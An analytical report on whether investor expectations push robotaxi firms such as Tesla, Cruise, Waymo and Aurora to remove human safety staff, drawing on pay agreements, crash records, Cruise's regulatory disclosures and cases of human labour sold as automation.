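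Pony.ai announced in *PONY AI Inc. Realized Gen-7 Robotaxi city-wide UE Breakeven* (2025) that its newest robotaxis had broken even across Guangzhou, with an average of 23 orders per vehicle a day. The figures covered two weeks just after the commercial launch, when new users were signing up quickly, so they are weak evidence about an ordinary month. Pony.ai also said its software and fleet management had helped keep the ratio of remote assistants to vehicles efficient, but gave no figure. High demand can also be expensive to create. WeRide's trips in Guangzhou roughly quadrupled in one quarter with the help of promotional incentives.

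Baidu (2026), the Chinese internet company that runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, reported that its fleet drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter and had reached 30 cities. Its robotaxi update did not cover remote staffing or profit per vehicle, so it cannot be used to check the other two firms' claims.

A robotaxi company can lose money even if its vehicles break even. Elektroniktidningen wrote in 2026 that no robotaxi business was making money yet, and that WeRide had lost $231 million in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, WeRide spent about $53 million on research and development and made an operating loss of about $63 million. Remote staff are unlikely to account for much of a loss that large.

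Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026 and an operating loss of $68.7 million for the quarter, according to wallstreet-online. If it still had 20 vehicles per operator, it needed about 138 operators on duty. At an assumed $6 an hour in China, they would have cost roughly $1.8 million over the quarter, so dismissing all of them would have reduced the loss by less than 3 per cent. Even at $30 an hour, the reduction would have been about 13 per cent.

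## How investor expectations affect staffing

The wages of a few safety monitors are trivial to a company the size of Tesla. On 22 January 2026, Tesla began offering public rides in Austin, Texas, with no monitor in "a few" of its robotaxis. Assuming ten cars in service for 12 hours a day and monitors who cost $30 an hour, this would save about $1.3 million a year. Tesla's shares rose by as much as 4 per cent that afternoon, according to Bloomberg News' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026). The company was worth well over $1 trillion, so at its peak the rise added more than $40 billion to its market value.

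A gap this large suggests that firms have a motive for removing staff that has little to do with payroll. If all four premises of the argument hold, firms may remove staff before the safety evidence justifies it.

| Premise | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's value rests on the driverless service it is expected to run at large scale | Prices far above what present earnings justify; models that credit most of the value to robotaxis | A price that present sales and profits can explain |
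| Investors treat an empty driver's seat as evidence that this scale is coming | Share prices that rise across many announcements by more than the market explains | No average rise once market movements are taken out |
| Managers gain from reaching it | Pay, bonuses or funding that depend on driverless operation | Pay that depends equally on safety |
| The gain outweighs the penalties for acting too early | Safety criteria that a firm relaxed as a deadline approached | Firms that missed deadlines and kept their staff |

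### What investors are paying for

In October 2025, Tesla's shares traded at about 260 times annual earnings. If a buyer valued the existing business at 26 times earnings, which would be generous for a carmaker, that business would account for a tenth of the price, and the rest would be a bet on growth.

Tesla's share price does not directly show how much investors are betting on robotaxis. In a 2024 model, ARK Invest, a fund manager that holds Tesla shares, attributed nearly 90 per cent of the company's value in 2029 to robotaxis. Other investors may care more about humanoid robots or batteries. In a presentation to shareholders, Tesla (2025) promised "another massive wave of transformational growth", with autonomy as one part of it.

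Waymo is a clearer example because it sells little except rides. Investors valued it at more than $45 billion in October 2024 and at $126 billion in February 2026. Its weekly paid rides grew from about 150,000 to 400,000 over roughly the same period, so value and rides both nearly tripled. Assuming an average fare of $20, the 2026 valuation was about 300 times a year's fares. Investors plainly expected the service to become much larger, though enthusiasm for anything connected with AI had also grown.

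### Whether an empty seat raises the price

Shares in Uber and Lyft fell by more than 3 per cent on the day of Tesla's robotaxi announcement, then recovered some of the loss. A general rally would have lifted all three companies, so traders were probably responding to the announcement.

Even so, one day's movement is weak evidence. The 4 per cent was a high point during trading, not a closing gain. Tesla's shares are volatile, trading between $212 and $489 in the year to October 2025. Musk had also promised rides without monitors for months, and in December he had announced tests with nobody in the cars. Investors who believed him may have bought earlier, so the rise on the day may understate the effect.

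An event study deals with some of these problems by removing the part of a share's movement that the wider market explains:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual drift and β measures how strongly it follows the market. Tesla's β is about 2. If the market rose by 0.5 per cent that day, Tesla would have risen by about 1 per cent without any news, which leaves an abnormal return of 3 per cent. If Tesla's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 3 per cent, the share would move at least that far, up or down, on nearly a third of ordinary days. An average abnormal return of 3 per cent across 25 announcements would be much harder to attribute to chance, provided that the researcher also included the announcements that did not raise the share price.

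The same caution applies to bad news. On 24 October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. General Motors (GM) reported quarterly results the same day and withdrew its profit forecast because of a strike, so its share price that day cannot show what the permits were worth.

Two decisions are evidence that investors care whether autonomous cars still need safety drivers. In September 2019, the bank Morgan Stanley cut its estimate of Waymo's value from $175 billion to $105 billion, partly because safety drivers were staying in the cars for longer than it had expected. In 2018, the SoftBank Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, with $1.35 billion of it due only when Cruise's vehicles were ready for commercial deployment. In February 2022, as it opened its driverless cars to the public, Cruise announced that it would receive this money. GM then bought SoftBank's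 stake and made the payment itself. The condition did not mention safety drivers, but Cruise met it by running cars without them.

An empty seat is also an imprecise sign of reduced staffing. Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* reported on video showing Tesla cars with monitors inside following the supposedly unsupervised ones. Investors who bought shares because of the announcement could not have known how much oversight Tesla had given up.

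### What Musk's pay depends on

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award that could give Musk up to 423.7 million shares. About 77 per cent of the votes for or against it were in favour. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, contains the agreement and the summary from the proxy statement that shareholders received before voting.

The award has 12 equal parts. To earn the first, Musk must raise Tesla's market value to $2 trillion and meet any one of 12 operational goals. The second requires $2.5 trillion and two goals, and the last requires $8.5 trillion and all 12. Musk profits only from the rise in the share price above $334.09, its level when the board made the award. The first part would be worth roughly $8 billion to him at a market value of $2 trillion, based on the share count that Tesla used.

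One goal is to average a million robotaxis in commercial operation over three months. The agreement defines a robotaxi as a vehicle that uses Tesla's driving software to offer transport "without a human driver in the vehicle". It does not mention safety monitors, remote assistance or remote driving. On a literal reading, the Austin cars with a monitor in the passenger seat already qualified, while Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, which have safety drivers, did not, though the independent directors who administer the award have the final say. The robotaxi goal therefore gave Musk no obvious reason to remove the monitors in January.

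The award gives its recipient an indirect reason to remove the monitors eventually. A million cars in service for 12 hours a day, each with a monitor, would need about 2.1 million full-time workers. At $30 an hour, they would cost $131 billion a year. Eight of the award's other goals are annual profit targets, the lowest of which is $50 billion.

The timing rules discourage haste. Musk has ten years to meet the goals, and Tesla's market value must average above each threshold over both six months and 30 days, so a one-day jump earns him nothing. Shares he earns in the first five years do not become his until March 2033. But once he meets a goal, it counts permanently, and none of the 12 goals measures safety.

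The agreement also protects Musk if laws or government action outside Tesla's control substantially impede the robotaxi goal. In that case, he can earn shares from September 2028 based on market value alone, without meeting the required number of operational goals. This reduces his incentive to deploy against a regulator's wishes. It also softens a penalty that should deter a firm from removing staff too early, although the directors might decide that a suspension after a crash was within Tesla's control.

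Board chair Robyn Denholm said in an interview, whose transcript Tesla filed, that the targets were the company's goals as well as Musk's. Even investors who opposed the award wanted faster progress. They complained that the board's pursuit of Musk seemed to have "delayed progress on meeting key goals like full self-driving" in a letter published in October by SHARE (2025), a Canadian organisation for responsible investors. SOC Investment Group's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2025) put the same letter on the public record. Both sides of the vote therefore put pressure on Tesla's managers, though neither asked them to cut monitors.

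### What Musk promised and what followed

Musk has given investors dates for driverless service since at least 2019. Levin (2026) recalled Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis by 2020 in *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years*. AlphaStreet's transcript of Tesla's July 2025 results call includes his promise about half the US population, which he made subject to regulatory approval. The financial site Longport reported his forecast for Austin from the October call.

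| When | What Musk said | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A million robotaxis by 2020 | Tesla's first robotaxi service opened in June 2025, with monitors |
| July 2025 | Autonomous rides for about half the US population by the end of the year | A service in Austin, and one in the Bay Area with safety drivers |
| October 2025 | No safety driver in most of Austin by the end of the year | Public rides without monitors began on 22 January 2026, in a few cars |
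| 2025 | 500 cars by the end of the year | A student's tracker found 32, with usually fewer than ten in service at once |

By October, Musk had reduced his promise to serve half the population to eight to ten metropolitan areas. On that month's earnings call, he was "100% confident" that Tesla could solve unsupervised driving and make it much safer than a human driver, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Another AlphaStreet transcript shows that he cited this new clarity as a reason to expand production. A company that builds factories based on such a forecast has more to lose if its cars still need human monitors.

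These missed dates are evidence that promises to investors do not determine staffing on their own. Tesla kept monitors in the cars carrying the public after the deadline for removing them, and Musk told investors in July that "we are being very cautious". Tesla's shares also remained extremely expensive after years of missed forecasts, so missing a date evidently did him little harm.

The January removal is harder to interpret. It came three weeks after the deadline and six days before Tesla reported its annual results. The cars had been involved in nine crashes in six months, according to Bloomberg News, and Electrek noted that Tesla withholds its crash descriptions from the public. An outsider cannot tell whether the software had met a standard that Tesla set in advance or whether Musk wanted good news before the results. Dated release criteria would help, especially if they showed whether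 Tesla changed them after Musk named the deadline.

### Cruise's targets and expansion

GM bought Cruise in 2016 and hoped it would help turn the carmaker into a transportation company, according to Fortune (2024). In 2017, GM told investors it expected to launch a robotaxi service in 2019, but Cruise postponed the launch to do more testing. In October 2021, GM said Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. Vogt told an investor conference in September 2022 to expect $1 billion in 2025.

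At $20 a ride, earning $1 billion a year would take nearly a million rides a week, more than twice what Waymo provided in early 2026. Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022, according to the programmer Dan Luu, who published notes on the later inquiry. It therefore had about three years from its first fares to reach that scale.

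Cruise grew quickly, and its problems became more visible. In March 2023, one of its driverless cars hit a San Francisco bus because the software mispredicted how an articulated bus moves, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* explains. In August, California's utilities commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the firm to halve its San Francisco fleet. That November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 driverless systems, according to NHTSA.

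### The crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. The Nissan's driver fled. Firefighters used heavy rescue equipment to free the pedestrian, who survived with serious injuries.

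The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the cause, which Cruise later published. The software had tracked the Nissan and the pedestrian correctly, but it classified the impact as a side collision. It was programmed to pull over after a side collision and make an emergency stop only after a frontal one. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not detect that the car was already in the outermost lane. According to Luu, Cruise's cars could travel up to 100 feet during such a manoeuvre. This one stopped sooner only because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a sensor fault.

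The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian while moving to reach a minimal risk condition. Someone in the driver's seat would probably have known that the car had hit a person and kept it stopped. But this was one crash, and according to Luu's notes it was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. It does not show that Cruise was wrong, given the evidence it had then, to remove its safety drivers two years earlier.

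Remote staff did not stop the car, and it is unclear whether they could have. Matt Wood, a Cruise director, wrote that the car was stationary in the first remote session and then drove forward. Gil West, the chief operating officer, wrote that it had moved before the remote connection. One remote assistant reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet, and another reported that the car was already pulling over. Cruise laid both off before outside investigators learned of these accounts. One then declined an interview and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) noted that the inquiry never established exactly what the remote team saw.

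### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan to examine how it had dealt with officials and the press. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, but did not interview the regulators. Cruise filed the full report with the utilities commission (Cruise, 2024).

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video without commentary. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. After the meeting with the DMV, one employee wrote that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, even though the rules required a description of what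 happened after a crash.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

At a meeting of senior leaders on the afternoon after the crash, safety and engineering staff asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a fix. Vogt and West refused, and the fleet kept running for three more weeks with the same collision response. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and two days later Cruise paused driverless operations across the country, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*.

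The fines were small, totalling about $2.1 million. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had offered the utilities commission $75,000 to settle a case that could have cost it $1.5 million. It eventually paid $112,500, plus $1.5 million in a separate settlement with NHTSA and a criminal fine. The other consequences were much more serious. Vogt resigned in November 2023, nine more people left in December, and Cruise cut 24 per cent of its workforce, according to CBT News.

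Cruise returned to a few cities in 2024 with people behind the wheel. On 10 December that year, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, after investing more than $10 billion in Cruise. It cited the time and money needed to build up the service and the growing competition. The crash had made both problems worse, because Cruise lost its permits, its managers and more than a year as a result. But GM might have made the same decision without the crash, because the target of $1 billion in revenue in 2025 would have been very hard to reach even if the fleet had kept operating.

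### How far pressure explains staffing at Cruise

The record has plenty of evidence of commercial pressure at Cruise but much less about staffing. Cruise began testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat in December 2020, at first with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. GM did not announce its $50 billion target until October 2021, so the target cannot have caused Cruise to remove its first safety drivers, though it may have affected how fast Cruise put driverless cars on the street afterwards. SoftBank's condition dates from 2018, so it could have influenced the first removal, but no public document shows that it did.

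Vogt and West's reasons for refusing to ground the fleet are also unclear, since Luu's notes do not record them. They may have been thinking about revenue, bad publicity or how rare such a crash was. The inquiry described at length how preoccupied Cruise's leaders were with the press that day.

Quinn Emanuel's inquiry did not assess whether Cruise had enough remote assistants, because the firm left questions about the safety of Cruise's operations to people with engineering expertise. Vogt claimed that Cruise had more than enough. Proving that investors' expectations had reduced staffing would require budgets, hiring plans or emails in which managers chose fewer people in order to meet a target. Uber's move to one operator per car comes closer to showing such an effect, but its link to a launch date is still an inference.

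### Why investors might prefer caution

Cruise's history also supports the opposing case. In 2021, investors valued the company at about $30 billion, and less than four years later its owner closed the robotaxi business. An investor who understood this risk would want managers to keep safety staff for longer. The comparison is simple: removing staff early pays only if

gain from moving early > added chance of a ruinous crash × value lost

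If moving a year sooner would have added $3 billion to Cruise's $30 billion value, an additional 10 per cent chance of losing everything would have cancelled the gain. If the additional chance were 1 per cent, moving early would still have looked attractive. The decision therefore depends largely on how managers estimate a small probability that they cannot measure well, and optimistic managers will move earlier than others.

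Managers and owners can also weigh a delay against a crash differently. A manager whose shares are worth nothing until the company reaches a milestone gains from success and loses little more from a crash than from a delay. This concern applies less to Musk, who already owned more than a tenth of Tesla before the award and would lose a fortune if its value collapsed. It applies more to a company that will run out of money within a year. If such a company can raise its next round only by demonstrating a car with no one in it, a delay may ruin it as surely as a crash would.

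Outsiders can act before a crash. A truck maker's request led Aurora to put an observer back in the driver's seat. Insurers can charge more for a fleet with weak safety evidence, or refuse to cover it. Pony.ai's falling premiums suggest that insurers do adjust their prices, but they have no such influence over a firm that covers its own losses. Regulators have the strongest powers, but they suspended Cruise's permits only after someone had been badly hurt. In August, the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its fleet, a milder step that did not change how a Cruise car responded to a collision.

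### Waymo's slower path

Waymo disappointed investors but kept its safety drivers. Bloomberg News dates its driverless service to late 2018, but the paid service that began that December still had people behind the wheel. Morgan Stanley later cut its estimate of Waymo's value by $70 billion, and Waymo waited another year before opening fully driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020.

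Waymo also missed its growth forecasts. In 2018, it said that a planned fleet of Jaguars could provide up to a million trips a day. By January 2026, the company was providing about 450,000 a week, according to Levin, or roughly 64,000 a day. Despite the delay, investors paid far more for the company in 2026, once it had grown, than when it first raised outside money in 2020.

This is strong evidence against the idea that investors force every firm to remove people early, but weaker evidence about firms with less money. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, could pay for years of testing out of its advertising profits, whereas Cruise depended on a carmaker with much thinner margins and Aurora must raise money from the public markets. Waymo may also have had better software, in which case its patience explains only part of its success.

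Deterrence did not work well at Cruise. When engineers there asked Vogt and West to ground the fleet, both managers knew that Uber had suspended testing after the death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018 and had given up its self-driving unit to Aurora less than three years later.

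## When a service can be called unsupervised

Tesla removed the safety monitors from some of its Austin robotaxis in January 2026, and investors who bought its shares that month were relying on the empty seat as evidence that the cars no longer needed supervision. But a firm may leave the seat empty either because the software no longer needs a monitor or because the monitor now works from a following car or a remote desk. The firm may call the service "unsupervised" or "driverless" in either case.

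### Removed or relocated

An outsider can tell these cases apart by listing everyone who could affect the vehicle's movement before and after the change. Both lists should record what each person can do (steer, stop the vehicle or only advise it), how many vehicles they cover, and how quickly they can act once a hazard appears.

If someone on the later list can do the missing person's job just as quickly, the firm has only moved its supervision. If the remaining people need longer, the vehicle has lost protection against sudden hazards, although it can still get help with a blocked lane. If nobody can do the job, the firm has removed that supervision, and the software must operate without human help.

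Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 40 metres ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 30 miles per hour, and the software does not react. The car needs about 13 metres to stop under hard braking, so a person has two seconds to notice and act. An alert monitor with a stop button might stop the car in time. Cruise said its remote assistants answered nearly all sessions within three seconds. That is quick when a car is blocked, but it would be too slow here even if the car had asked for help.

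In the strict sense, a service is unsupervised if nobody who could intervene is watching the vehicle drive. Waymo's service roughly fits this definition because its agents wait for requests, though it still relies on a substantial staff. Tesla uses the word to mean that no employee with a safety role is in the car, which is a weaker claim and easier to check.

### Tesla's monitors in Austin

When Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025, the monitors sat in the front passenger seat. Some later reports overstated what the monitors could do by calling them safety drivers.

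On 22 January 2026, Tesla began giving public rides without safety monitors in the cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its self-driving work, wrote that it was starting with "a few unsupervised vehicles" and would raise their share over time, as Levin reported. One rider filmed another Tesla following his robotaxi. According to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*, he said he thought Tesla was using it "for validation", but nobody had officially confirmed its purpose. Electrek, however, concluded that Tesla had just moved the monitors to a different vehicle.

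The videos support the claim that cars followed the robotaxi, but not everything Electrek inferred from them. If the people in those cars could stop the robotaxi by radio, they were still supervising it, though with a worse view than before because the robotaxi would hide a pedestrian directly in front of it. If they could only record what it did, they were observers, and the robotaxi no longer had a monitor.

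The table applies the test to each arrangement. Remote operators were available in all three.

| Arrangement in Austin | Who could act besides remote operators | What they could do | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor aboard, from June 2025 | The monitor | Stop the car | Within a second or two, if watching |
| Following car, filmed in January 2026 | People in the car behind | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
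| Nobody aboard or behind | No employee | Nothing | Remote operators act only after a request for help |

### What the evidence can establish

The evidence on how far Tesla extended this change varies in quality. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* and Boston 25 News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* used counts from Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced website. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) also relied on crowdsourced data.

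The mileage figures come from Tesla. Compton (2026), *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, and Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reported figures that Tesla executives announced. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) drew on the company's safety report. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) took its fleet count from Texas's public register of automated vehicles.

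| When in 2026 | What the source reported | Kind of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | About four unsupervised cars still active in Austin, down from eight, out of 37 robotaxis | Crowdsourced count | Jalopnik |
| July | 380,000 unsupervised miles | Company statement | Compton |
| August | No monitor on any of 170 tracked Austin rides, in 54 cars | Crowdsourced count | Bonk |
| 3 September | One million unsupervised miles | Company statement | Teslarati |
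| 3 September | More than 200 unsupervised cars in six cities | Crowdsourced count | Boston 25 News |
| 18 October | 3.1 million miles with no safety employee aboard | Company statement | Tesla Mag |
| 17 November | 1,507 Tesla vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas | State register | Teslarati |

For most riders, the safety monitors left Tesla's Austin robotaxis at some point between the spring and August. Some accounts date the whole change to January, including UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*, which reports that Tesla removed the monitors that month and launched a fully driverless service. Two months later, however, the tracker's users could find only a handful of cars without monitors.

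Electrek argued in January that if Tesla was still running mostly supervised cars six months later, that would show the true state of the technology. By the August count, seven months after the launch, the tracker's users were finding no monitors in Austin. Critics who expected the January rides to remain a publicity exercise were wrong.

If the 170 rides were a random sample, and more than about 1.8 per cent of all Austin rides still had a monitor, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of finding none. The real uncertainty is greater, because the rides took place in only 54 cars and the people who report them are not typical passengers. Still, it would be hard for Tesla to keep many monitors in its cars without any appearing in the data. Riders can see an empty seat, so their reports are good evidence that a person has left the cabin, but they can't show whether somebody is watching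 from a desk.

Tesla's mileage figures need more careful interpretation. In July, it claimed "zero notable incidents", but the word "notable" could exclude many incidents. Tesla had already reported several crashes to NHTSA, most of them minor. In September, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) pointed out that Tesla had not released detailed safety data or broken its total down by city.

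The October safety report filled part of that gap. Austin accounted for about 68 per cent of the miles, Dallas for 20 per cent and Houston for 7 per cent, with the rest in three Florida cities. Tesla included every crash it had reported to NHTSA, even if a remote operator was assisting the car or driving it at the time. However, it counted injured people only in crashes where the robotaxi made the first contact. In one example Tesla gave, another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign. Someone went to hospital, but Tesla did not count the injury. The exclusion is reasonable for judging fault, but it means that people may have been hurt in a crash listed with zero "injured".

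On 2 December, Tesla claimed that its robotaxis had driven ten million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether this included supervised rides or testing. Earlier figures suggest it might. Tesla's counter rose by about 75,000 miles a day in the week to 25 October, when it stood at 3.6 million. Reaching ten million by 2 December would have taken an average of 167,000 miles a day from then. The fleet was growing quickly and may have driven that far, but supervised miles would more simply explain some of the increase.

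The register reliably shows which vehicles are permitted to operate without a driver, but not whether they are carrying passengers or have been driven at all. It listed 42 Tesla vehicles when it became public in late May, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026), and more than 35 times as many by mid-November.

### Remote drivers

Without the monitors, Tesla's remote operators are the main people left on the list. In its letter to Markey, the company said the operators might take direct control as a last resort "in rare cases", according to Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*. Crash reports show that some of those cases ended in collisions.

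Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) described three crashes involving remote operators. In July 2025, a robotaxi would not move forward and its safety monitor asked for support. A remote operator took over, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator drove the car into a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. In May, an operator was getting a car out of a dead-end road in Houston when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles per hour. Nobody was hurt in the Houston crash.

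*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter strongly critical of Tesla, reports that the total had reached five crashes by late November, three of them since 22 January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took control. These operators were moving stuck cars, much as Tesla had told Markey they would, rather than watching cars at normal speed and catching the software's mistakes. The crashes are therefore not evidence that Tesla had moved its monitors' work to remote operators.

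Electrek made a weaker argument when it noted that every remote intervention in a crash report had ended in a collision. Interventions that go well produce no crash report. Calculating the share that end in a collision requires knowing how often operators take control, and Tesla, like its rivals, withholds that figure.

The crashes raise doubts about remote driving as a way to free a vehicle. Senator Markey's office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 9 miles per hour, a car moves about 1.2 metres in that time, enough to reach a fence before the operator sees how close it is. Tesla has not disclosed its delay. In the two earlier crashes, the car hit something even though the monitor who had asked for help was there. Perhaps the monitor and the operator each assumed that the other had the better view.

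The public could not have learned any of this before May 2026, because Tesla had redacted the narrative in every crash report. That month, it released all 17 narratives it had filed. Electrek, which had pressed for their release, acknowledged that they mostly cleared Tesla of blame, because inattentive human drivers had caused most of the collisions. But the narratives also revealed the first two remote-driving crashes. Motorhead found that Tesla had not marked a remote operator in the relevant field in two of its five reports, so in those two only the narrative disclosed who was driving.

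It is unclear whether Tesla's staff also watch the cars continuously. Electrek pointed to a company photograph of a control room with steering wheels in the background, and to Musk's remark before the launch that "we can't screw up". The steering wheels are evidence of equipment for remote driving, which Tesla has since confirmed, but not that anyone watches each car between requests. If Tesla accurately described its queue to Markey, its remote operators are not watching continuously, but other staff could be.

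### Where Tesla stood in November

By November 2026, Tesla was running robotaxis without monitors in Austin, Dallas, Houston and three Florida cities, according to both the company and the tracker data. Tesla had probably stopped using following cars as well, because providing one for each of several hundred robotaxis would have taken at least as many employees as the monitors did, and riders would have noticed.

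Two Tesla services fit this description less well. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still had people driving because it lacked the California permits for driverless passenger service. When it announced its San Antonio service, it did not specify whether safety operators would be in the cars, according to UA.News, so anyone applying the test there would first have had to check the cars for operators.

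Tesla had also begun using the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reported that public rides started in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November. Because the Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, removing the safety driver is harder to reverse than in a Model Y, where Tesla could put someone back behind the wheel the next day.

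The design also changes who can help after a failure. A police officer or tow driver can drive a stranded Model Y out of the road if its controls are unlocked. Nobody can do that with a Cybercab, so the software, a remote operator or a tow truck has to move it. Motorhead included a video that it described as an Austin police officer talking to a Cybercab's remote operator.

Private owners may soon face the same problem. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that Tesla told investors in October that it hoped to deliver Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, and that unsupervised driving in customers' cars would arrive in mid-2027. A robotaxi company employs people to deal with a car that stops on a level crossing, but the owner of a Cybercab will be sitting inside it with no way to steer it off.

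### Aurora's observer

On 1 May 2025, Aurora announced that its trucks had begun carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. About two weeks later, its chief executive, Chris Urmson, wrote on the company's website that the truck maker Paccar had asked for a person in that seat because the vehicles contained certain prototype parts. Aurora agreed and put a person back in the seat, although it maintained that its testing and safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use) showed this was unnecessary.

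Observers had already ridden in the back on some trips, so Aurora presented the change as a move from the back seat to the front. It said the observer would not operate the truck and the software would still do all the driving, including pulling over if something failed.

Aurora's description can be correct and still leave out an important change in who could intervene. A person behind the wheel does not lower the truck's SAE level if the design does not depend on them. But Aurora's remote specialists can only advise a truck, so nobody could have steered or braked on a trip with an empty cab. Afterwards, someone sat within reach of the wheel and pedals, and would probably use them if the truck were heading for a barrier, even if that was not their job.

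The protection an observer adds depends on whether they are watching. Psychological research on monitoring gives little reason to be confident that they are, particularly when their employer has publicly called them unnecessary. Observers also have different training and instructions from safety drivers. Aurora's miles with an observer are therefore not equivalent to ordinary supervised testing or to miles with an empty cab.

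The observer's return shows that a developer's safety case may not satisfy the other companies involved. Paccar's name was on the trucks, and it would have shared the bad publicity after a crash. The reason Paccar gave concerned parts of its own vehicle, so the observer's return is not evidence that Aurora's software had performed badly.

With an observer in the cab, a truck no longer saves a driver's wages, and it can travel only as far as the observer's shift allows unless a second observer takes over. Aurora accepted these drawbacks while investors were watching its launch closely, which counts against the view that commercial pressure always leads companies to remove people from vehicles. However, Aurora depended on Paccar for its trucks, so it may have had little choice.

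Aurora's share price does not reliably show what investors thought of the observer. Earlier that month, the company had announced that Sterling Anderson, one of its founders, was leaving, and the effects of the two pieces of news on the price are hard to separate.

Aurora later told investors that it planned to run trucks from another manufacturer, International, without an observer in 2026, but that plan does not establish who is riding in the cabs now. In February 2026, Interiano wrote to Markey about an "active fleet of driverless trucks" and did not mention observers. Markey had asked about remote staff, so the omission was not an evasion, but a senator who read only that letter could easily have assumed the cabs were empty. Aurora calls a truck "driverless" when no person drives it, even if someone is sitting in the driver's seat.

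### Human work sold as automation

A robotaxi passenger can at least see whether anyone else is in the car, but a drive-through customer cannot tell whether the voice on the speaker depends on software or on a worker in another country.

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that it said could take drive-through orders by itself. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the company had misled investors about the system. Until September 2022, every unit in commercial use ran on another company's speech recognition technology, which Presto had not disclosed. Presto then introduced its own version and claimed that this version eliminated the need for people to take orders. The SEC found that the vast majority of orders on that version still needed human help.

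Presto had disclosed some of this before the SEC acted. It said in 2023 filings that remote agents in countries such as the Philippines helped with more than 70 per cent of orders. It also changed its marketing claim that the system handled over 95 per cent of orders without human intervention. The new version referred only to intervention by restaurant staff, so it could be true even if a remote worker corrected every order. Presto had moved human work out of the restaurant, as a robotaxi firm does when it moves a monitor to a following car.

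Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop violating the law but imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and weak finances.

The allegations against Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any retailer's website with a single tap, are more serious. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors. Federal prosecutors allege that he told them the app used artificial intelligence and needed people only for unusual cases, when its automation rate was effectively zero. They say hundreds of contractors, mainly at a call centre in the Philippines, were entering the orders by hand.

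In April 2025, prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC filed a civil case. The allegations have not been proven. The Information, a technology news site, had reported in 2022 that people handled between 60 and 100 per cent of Nate's transactions during 2021. Even at 60 per cent, people would have been handling far more than the unusual cases. The company ran out of money and sold its assets in early 2023, and prosecutors said its investors lost almost everything.

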